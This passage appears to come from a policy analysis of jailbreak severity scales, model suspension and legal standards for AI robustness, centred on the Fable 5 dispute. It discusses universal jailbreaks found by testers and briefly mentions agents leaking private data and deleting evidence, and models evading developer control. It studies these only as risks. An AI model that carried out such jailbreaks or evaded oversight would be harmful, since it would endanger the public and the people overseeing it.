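A rule about universal jailbreaks fits the third case worst, because a single answer could do enormous damage. A rule about new abilities handles that case correctly, but applying it requires testing what other models can do, which takes time when a jailbreak may already be in use.

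The government's treatment of other models doesn't fit a universal-jailbreak rule either. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was still available in June, when Anthropic cited it as evidence that Fable 5 had revealed nothing new. In July, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared at least as severe as the one behind the Fable 5 order. OpenAI had worked to block them before launch, and the model stayed on the market. Perhaps officials care most about how quickly a developer responds. Developers would have to guess officials' next decision, which may be why one person told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

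### Anthropic's draft severity scale

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it proposed that the industry agree on a way to grade jailbreaks and published an early draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The draft drew on feedback from the government and from industry partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Assessors use the scale to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
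|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do as much | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn a known jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
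| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public, or so obvious that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that produces work impressive to a professional hacker has a high capability gain, but using it could still require someone who is very good at manipulating language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick out the few correct answers is supplying the expertise the model was supposed to provide.

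The assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

Assessors may raise the resulting level afterwards but may not lower it. They might raise it because one output is very dangerous, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix will be available soon, or because attackers could combine the jailbreak with others. The rule stops a developer from arguing down a high score after seeing the total, but not from scoring the axes low to begin with.

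In the Amazon case, the severity score depends almost entirely on the first axis, capability gain. Anthropic's tests imply a gain of zero, which would make the jailbreak CJS-0. An assessor who thought the technique might also reveal harder flaws would score the gain above zero and then have to count the other three axes. Those scores could be high, because the technique was very easy to use, newspapers had described it, and people could try it on any code they liked. One disputed judgement could therefore move the jailbreak from the bottom of the scale to near the top.

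Adding the scores also fits poorly with how risk works. Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm multiplies its terms, so a jailbreak that no attacker can find does no harm, however much help it would give, and neither does a famous one that gives no help. The draft applies this principle to capability gain, where a zero overrides everything else, but not to discoverability, so a dangerous technique that only one trusted researcher knows can still get a high level. That may be sensible for deciding how urgently to work on a fix, since secrets leak, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to take a model away from its users.

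The scale is for hacking, and its first axis gives the most weight to jailbreaks that help experts. For biological weapons, developers worry at least as much about novices, so a biological version would need a different first axis.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw publicly disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging tool. It imagines someone jailbreaking an AI model into finding the flaw, and scores the jailbreak at different times.

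In two versions of the example, the jailbreak happens in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives an attacker something new and valuable, so it gets a serious rating. In a third version, the model does the same thing today, when every security scanner detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. The capability gain is therefore zero, and the jailbreak is rated only CJS-0.

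A severity score therefore needs a date, since it can become outdated even if neither the model nor the jailbreak changes. That seems right, because blocking information that everyone already has protects nobody. But scoring a jailbreak against what is already available has the same weakness as other measures of marginal risk. If one developer releases a model that finds difficult flaws for anybody who asks, jailbreaking any similar model adds less capability. The scores for those jailbreaks fall, and other developers face less pressure to fix them, even though total risk may have gone up.

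The example also benefits from hindsight, because an assessor in November 2021 would not have known that Log4Shell existed. If the researchers who reported the jailbreak had tried it only on code with minor flaws, the assessor would probably have scored it near the bottom of the scale. That score might have been much too low until somebody tried the jailbreak on software with a serious flaw. A better assessment would test the jailbreak on a range of code, including some with difficult flaws that the assessors had kept secret.

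### Rival scales and the industry's proposal

CNAS proposed its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three largely overlap with Anthropic's. Universality is close to breadth, "unlocks" measures how dangerous the information is and whether people can already get it, and diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It records whether a jailbreak works for one message, a whole conversation, or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. This distinction matters because UK AISI needed only hours for a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked on single messages, but days for one that worked on longer tasks.

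The two proposals differ more over who should do the scoring. Anthropic's draft is for developers, to help them set priorities and explain themselves to officials. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try it on models from across the industry before assessing its severity. Such testing would have shown whether other models could do the same, the central question in the Fable 5 dispute, without relying on Anthropic's own tests. The process would also take time and staff, and the agencies would need access to many companies' models.

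In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as modelled on the scores that security specialists give software flaws, with grades for capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes in Anthropic's draft. The clearest change since the summer is that an industry body, rather than a single company, is proposing the scale. That gives it a better chance of wide use, but the companies whose products it grades still own it.

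Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects to that arrangement, comparing it to software vendors scoring their own flaws with their own systems. The newsletter's author would prefer scoring to be run by an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets widely used guidelines for software security. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI flaws that covers problems such as corrupted training data as well as jailbreaks. The author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success. But the concern about independence is fair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers dispute the severity of the jailbreaks FAR.AI brings them and decide alone how long a fix may take, even though FAR.AI tests models for many of these developers before release.

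### Lessons from two decades of scoring software flaws

Most of these proposals are modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each software flaw from 0 to 10. Vendors, customers and regulators have used it as a common way to discuss flaws for nearly twenty years. It has also caused problems that anyone designing a jailbreak scale would want to avoid.

Severity scores are useful only if different assessors reach similar ones. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic saw no capability gain, Moussouris saw no jailbreak, and the government saw a reason to use export controls. They disagreed partly because they had different incentives and partly because they had read different things, and a shared list of scoring axes doesn't change either.

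More mechanical rules can help where there is a record to apply them to. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades attacks on AI agents by the worst action the agent took, from 0, where it does only what its user asked, to 6, where it might send private data to an outsider and then delete the evidence. A program works out the level from the log of the agent's actions, so the same log always gets the same level. When the researchers had a panel of AI models grade the logs instead, the panel's levels were usually close to the program's, but the models shared a tendency to miss attacks that grew more serious from one step to the next. Agreement among assessors therefore doesn't guarantee that they are right. Capability gain would be harder to score automatically, because the log of a jailbroken conversation doesn't show what other tools could have done.

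For years, organisations also treated CVSS scores as measures of risk and used them to decide which flaws to fix first. A CVSS score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory. It doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected machine, or how much the machine matters. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone is no better than choosing at random.

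Specialists responded by adding other measures. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using it can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a decision framework that considers more of the circumstances.

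Anthropic's draft partly does this, because ease of weaponization and discoverability both affect how likely an attack is. But none of its axes covers whether anyone is already using the jailbreak, or what the model has access to. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

Unlike most software companies, AI developers run their models themselves, so they can search recent traffic for signs of a known technique. Anthropic keeps 30 days of Fable 5's traffic partly for this purpose. Such a search would have been difficult in the Amazon case, because requests to fix code are among the most common that programmers make.

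### When to withdraw a model

CVSS also never included a rule for withdrawing a product. It supplied a severity score, and agencies or companies decided separately how fast they had to act. Software vendors rarely need a withdrawal rule, because they usually publish a patch and leave customers to install it. The developer of a hosted AI model can fix it or switch it off for everyone at once, so suspending the model until it is fixed is a realistic option.

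The jailbreak scales don't yet fill this gap. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic doesn't specify a level at which it would suspend a model. CNAS lists possible responses in order of strength, from patching the jailbreak, through broader safeguard changes and user identity checks, to cutting off public access. It recommends stronger responses to greater risks but doesn't match specific responses to severity scores.

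Severity alone couldn't determine whether to suspend the model, because the case for suspension also depends on how long a fix takes. In the earlier worked example, about 38 people used a jailbreak posted online during the two weeks the developer needed to block it, and each added 0.1 expected deaths. Suspending the model for those two weeks would prevent up to 3.8 expected deaths. If the developer needed only one day, fewer than three people could use the jailbreak, and suspension would prevent about 0.3 expected deaths, even though the jailbreak is equally severe. Anthropic's draft accounts for the time a fix takes only by letting assessors raise the severity level when no fix is in sight.

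The harm a suspension does also matters, and it depends on how precisely the developer can restrict access. The June order formally applied to foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to verify who its users were, Americans would have kept access to Fable 5, including the defenders whose work Moussouris wanted to protect. American attackers would have kept access too, so the order would have stopped only some of the people who might have misused the jailbreak.

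## What laws, governments and standards bodies require

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States sets a number for how hard a model must be to jailbreak. Legislators have used words such as "appropriate" instead, so the robustness a developer must achieve depends mostly on who interprets those words. AI laws do set numbers for other things, such as the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, the deaths that make a harm catastrophic and the hours allowed for reporting an incident.

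### The European Union's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must also be resilient to unauthorised outsiders who try to change the systems' behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. This requirement fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks, since a jailbreaker is usually an authorised user. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the company that makes the system assesses its own compliance, though national authorities can check afterwards.

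These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The models behind chatbots come under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find, but the article sets no minimum level of robustness.

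A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, each developer divides a risk such as cyberattack into tiers, decides what would make the risk acceptable, leaves a safety margin, and doesn't go ahead if the risk is too high. The developer's safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaks.

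The developer is the first to decide how much robustness is enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on "systemic risk acceptance determination", the Code's term for deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, illustrates how much the Code leaves open. In one tier, a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The developer would then have to check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. Although the sample defines the model's abilities with a precise number, it gives no number for how well the identity checks or other safeguards must work. METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that the matching safeguards may not be sufficient.

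The Code is more demanding about the policy as a whole. Signatories promise that it will be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A developer therefore can't excuse a weak policy by showing that its competitors' are equally weak. But if nobody knows how to stop a type of attack, even a state-of-the-art safeguard won't stop it, however dangerous the model is.

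Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore overrule a developer that considers its safeguards sufficient. The developer could challenge the decision in court, where judges would have to decide what "sufficiently robust" means.

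Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing harmonised standards on subjects including robustness and cybersecurity, and these could set a more exact level. Once the EU has formally adopted such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. If the standard includes a test and a pass mark, the committee that wrote it will in practice have decided how much robustness is enough. Many of the experts on these committees work for the companies that will have to meet the standards. The committees' work has run late, which was one reason for the postponement.

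### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model, though the law doesn't define adequacy.

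*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies check what the companies claim, and lawmakers can use the evidence when writing later laws.

California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks or making seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk. So it can punish a developer whose safeguards are weaker than promised, but not one that promised very little. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. If xAI had kept its old limit of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, answering 6% of them in a test could have put it in breach of the law. Proving that xAI had broken its current promise to accept only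 "acceptable" risk would be much harder.

California could reduce this problem by demanding more detail in companies' frameworks. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices the state has to make early on, and expect those choices to shape its approach for years. Making companies follow their own thresholds also doesn't ensure that the thresholds are well chosen, and Anterola and colleagues find that companies chose the existing ones ad hoc and with limited justification.

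New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned a developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could then have decided that a model's safeguards were too weak even if the developer had kept every promise. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law applies from January 2027. Singer and colleagues report that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

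### The White House

The federal government has relied mainly on executive orders and voluntary agreements. The June order is titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the administration announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it. If the framework sets a minimum for safeguards, customers and outside researchers can't find out what it is. Even if officials applied it consistently, their decisions could appear arbitrary, as the Fable 5 directive did.

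Voluntary measures can still pressure companies. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, describes a strong implication that uncooperative companies would face restrictions on releasing their products. A developer in that position has to satisfy officials regardless of the written rules.

On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he prefers for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the companies'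 side of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The administration has since given companies until December 31 to hire outside auditors, and Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for deciding what they should check. The January standards could become the first published federal minimum, but internal controls mostly concern how a company supervises its own work. A company could document every test, have the right person sign every decision, and still release a model that an expert can jailbreak in an hour.

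### Proposals in Congress

In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, including FAR.AI and Consumer Reports, asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to remain free to go further.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

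| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |

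The SAFE AI Act, outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), goes furthest in moving the decision away from developers. Officials would decide how much robustness is enough when they wrote the standards, after the bill passed. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, so officials would at first be able to stop a model without an agreed standard for deciding when to do so.

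Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's report that Anthropic has offered lawmakers a confidential draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

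The word "imminent" matters more than the numbers here. In the earlier worked example, 56 people a year got past a model's safeguards, which put the model over the risk limit. Each had a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, so the chance of an attack in any one year was about one in 1,800, and officials would struggle to call that imminent. Safeguards that fail this way create a small chance of enormous harm, which officials testing for imminence could miss until someone was already preparing an attack.

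Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic had already told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies it had been recommending to federal and state lawmakers since June. A narrow test would protect developers from another sudden order like the one against Fable 5, but it would do so by making most weak safeguards lawful.

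A House "kill switch" bill also uses numbers. Its possible triggers include conduct by an AI that leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. Such harm could justify switching a model off, but these thresholds don't help a developer decide before release whether its safeguards are good enough. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had instead discussed a duty of care together with a power to block unsafe models.

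### A hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and "how much protection is enough". It proposes that the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

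The paper borrows the idea from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic also modeled its old AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, so the main change is that the government would write the levels.

Biosafety levels mostly prescribe equipment and working practices, such as sealed cabinets and controlled airflow. Inspectors can check those, and decades of experience link them to fewer infections. A similar list for AI might require classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks and monitoring. But two systems with the same list of safeguards can differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. McKenzie and colleagues' pipeline, for example, had classifiers on inputs and outputs and still failed against an attack built for it. The agencies would therefore also need to specify how well the safeguards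 must perform and against whom, and nobody has agreed on those requirements.

### Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best-known government tester of AI models, but Britain has no law on frontier AI for it to enforce. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that it will get access to new models before release, or that any action will follow when its assessment of a model differs from the company's. Even if the institute found a universal jailbreak, it would have no power to delay the launch.

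The committee lists ten gaps in British rules. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. It concludes that the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide this, and that researchers should inform the decision. UK AISI can estimate how many hours a jailbreak takes, but its expertise doesn't give it the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

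The committee also wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, powers to restrict or halt deployment, and proof of safety before release. But most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, so a British standard might affect only what they sell in Britain. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill.

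### Technical standards

So far, standards bodies' AI documents mainly describe good process rather than set a numerical threshold for robustness. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which many American companies use, "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each organisation chooses how much risk to accept and uses the framework to manage it. NIST has also published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which gives testers a shared vocabulary and describes the limits of known defences.

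ETSI, a European standards body, has turned a British government code into baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI. Developers must test a system's security before release and should use independent testers. A developer that did no testing would violate these requirements, but they would not determine whether a model that took testers seven hours to break was ready for release.

NIST may be moving closer to measuring models. In July it announced an AI Technology Evaluation programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If NIST keeps the data secret, developers can't train their models on the test. A legislator or regulator could later set a pass mark for such a test, which NIST usually leaves to others.

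### How a court would decide

If someone uses a jailbroken model to hurt people, the victims might sue the developer for negligence. The court would have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and so would set a standard of robustness after the fact. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution whose cost, B, was less than the harm it would have prevented, or

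B < P × L

where P is the probability of the harm and L its size. If a precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability. The table applies this to an invented developer with three sets of safeguards to choose from.

| Safeguards | Cost per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Better | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million |
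| Strongest | $50 million | $20 million | $70 million |

Suppose moving from basic to better safeguards costs $20 million and prevents $60 million in harm. A developer that kept the basic ones would be negligent. If moving to the strongest safeguards costs another $30 million and prevents only $20 million more in harm, reasonable care doesn't require it. Harmless requests that the safeguards block should also count against them, which is one reason courts would find real cases much harder than this one.

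Courts also look at what others in the industry do, but they don't have to accept it as sufficient. In a 1932 case, the owners of two tugboats lost barges in a storm after failing to carry radios that would have warned them. The court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried such radios. A developer would be in an even weaker position if it had left out defences that its competitors used. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, for example, could help victims show that a model fell below common practice.

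A developer sued by victims could also argue that the attacker's crime, rather than the jailbreak, was the real cause of the harm, or that the attacker could have got the same help from another model. The second argument is based on marginal risk. If courts always accepted it, developers with equally weak safeguards could each escape liability by pointing to the others.

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the tiger hurts somebody, despite having taken precautions. The invented developer would pay for all the harm as well as its safeguards, so the last column of the table shows its yearly cost. It would still choose the better safeguards, because $60 million is the lowest total. The main difference is that the developer would do this calculation itself, with its own information, and victims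 would receive $40 million for the remaining harm. If the model earned less than $60 million a year, the developer would be better off not releasing it.

This works only if the developer can pay. Suppose the expected harm of $100 million comes from a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, and the company has $10 billion. It can lose at most $10 billion, so with basic safeguards its expected loss is only $10 million a year. Better safeguards would reduce that loss to $4 million but cost $20 million, so the company would save money by keeping the basic ones. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, unless the law also requires insurance or a similar guarantee. Kahn also writes that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source development, and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers.

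In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Whether this covers jailbreaks might depend on whether "unintended" means unintended by the developer or by the user, since the user who jailbreaks a model intends what it does.

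The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software. Victims must show that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but needn't show that its maker was careless. The maker's liability isn't reduced if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. A court could still decide that people aren't entitled to expect a model with no jailbreaks, but it would then have to decide how many hours of attack they are entitled to expect a model to withstand.

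### What buyers can demand

A large customer can set robustness requirements in a contract without waiting for a law or a court. FAR.AI has suggested that governments require its Minimal Standard when they buy AI, and a contract could go further. For example, a ministry might require that an email agent resist all 3,000 fresh prompt injections in a test. By the rule of three, that result would support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. The ministry could demand a stricter result or newer attacks when it renewed the contract, which is much easier than amending a statute.

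Governments have considerable leverage over companies that want their contracts. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were proposing safety measures to keep their federal contracts. The November policy paper on hazard levels proposes applying rules like those for weapons to AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. Suppliers would have to obtain independent testing before deployment and disclose known risks and the limits of their tests. The paper also argues that legal protections written for traditional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have anticipated the risks.

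A requirement is useful only if the buyer enforces it. In June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). But in October, a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's own AI projects don't always closely follow its guidelines for responsible AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

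Procurement also mainly protects the buyer. The ministry's test would make its email agent harder to hijack, but somebody planning an attack would use the public version of the model, which the contract might not cover. To protect the public through its purchases, a government would have to buy only from developers whose public models also met the standard.

### Fixed numbers or words such as "appropriate"

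A fixed number is easy to understand, and a developer under commercial pressure can't reinterpret it. But it can become outdated, as the thresholds for computing power show. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are stand-ins for dangerous abilities. If developers learned to train equally capable models with a third of the computation each year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 two years later. A law with the higher threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was written for.

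A legal threshold for robustness could become outdated even faster, because attackers improve as well as models. Suppose a law required that a universal jailbreak take skilled testers at least 100 hours to find, and a new automated tool cut that to ten. The developer would be in breach even though it hadn't changed the model. That may be the right result for public safety, but it would make the law hard to comply with. If the law instead accepted a pre-release test indefinitely, the model would stay legal, but the test result would no longer reflect how hard the model is to jailbreak.

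A law that capped the attack success rate at 1% would have to specify the requests, the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge, or developers could choose whichever made their models look best. Once the government published those details, developers could train their models on them. A workable limit would need something like the rules for testing smart cards, along with a set of attacks kept secret from developers.

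Vaguer wording avoids these problems and can cover an attack that no drafter foresaw. But some vague terms are more flexible than others, and they differ in how their requirements change when one developer finds a much better safeguard.

| Wording | Where it appears | Effect of one developer's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" | AI Act, Article 15 | None, unless an authority decides that the risk calls for it |
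| "State of the art" | AI Act, Article 55, and the EU Code | Should raise the level for everyone |
| "Industry-consensus best practices" | SB 53, as something a framework must address | None until most of the industry accepts it |
| Reasonable care | Negligence law | Evidence that others could have done more |

"State of the art" is the strictest of these when developers compete on safety, and SB 53's wording is the most lenient for a company that lags behind. But all four depend to some extent on what developers have already built. If the whole industry underinvests in safeguards, the state of the art stays low and an authority has little evidence that anything better is possible. A court can hold that an entire industry was careless, as in the tugboat case, but only after somebody has been harmed.

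Legislators can combine the two approaches by putting a general duty in the statute and letting a regulator set and revise the number. The EU already does this for computing power, since the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations without a new act of Parliament. The EU could not simply copy that arrangement for robustness, because two competent teams can spend a week attacking the same model and get very different results, whereas anyone can count the operations in a training run in roughly the same way.
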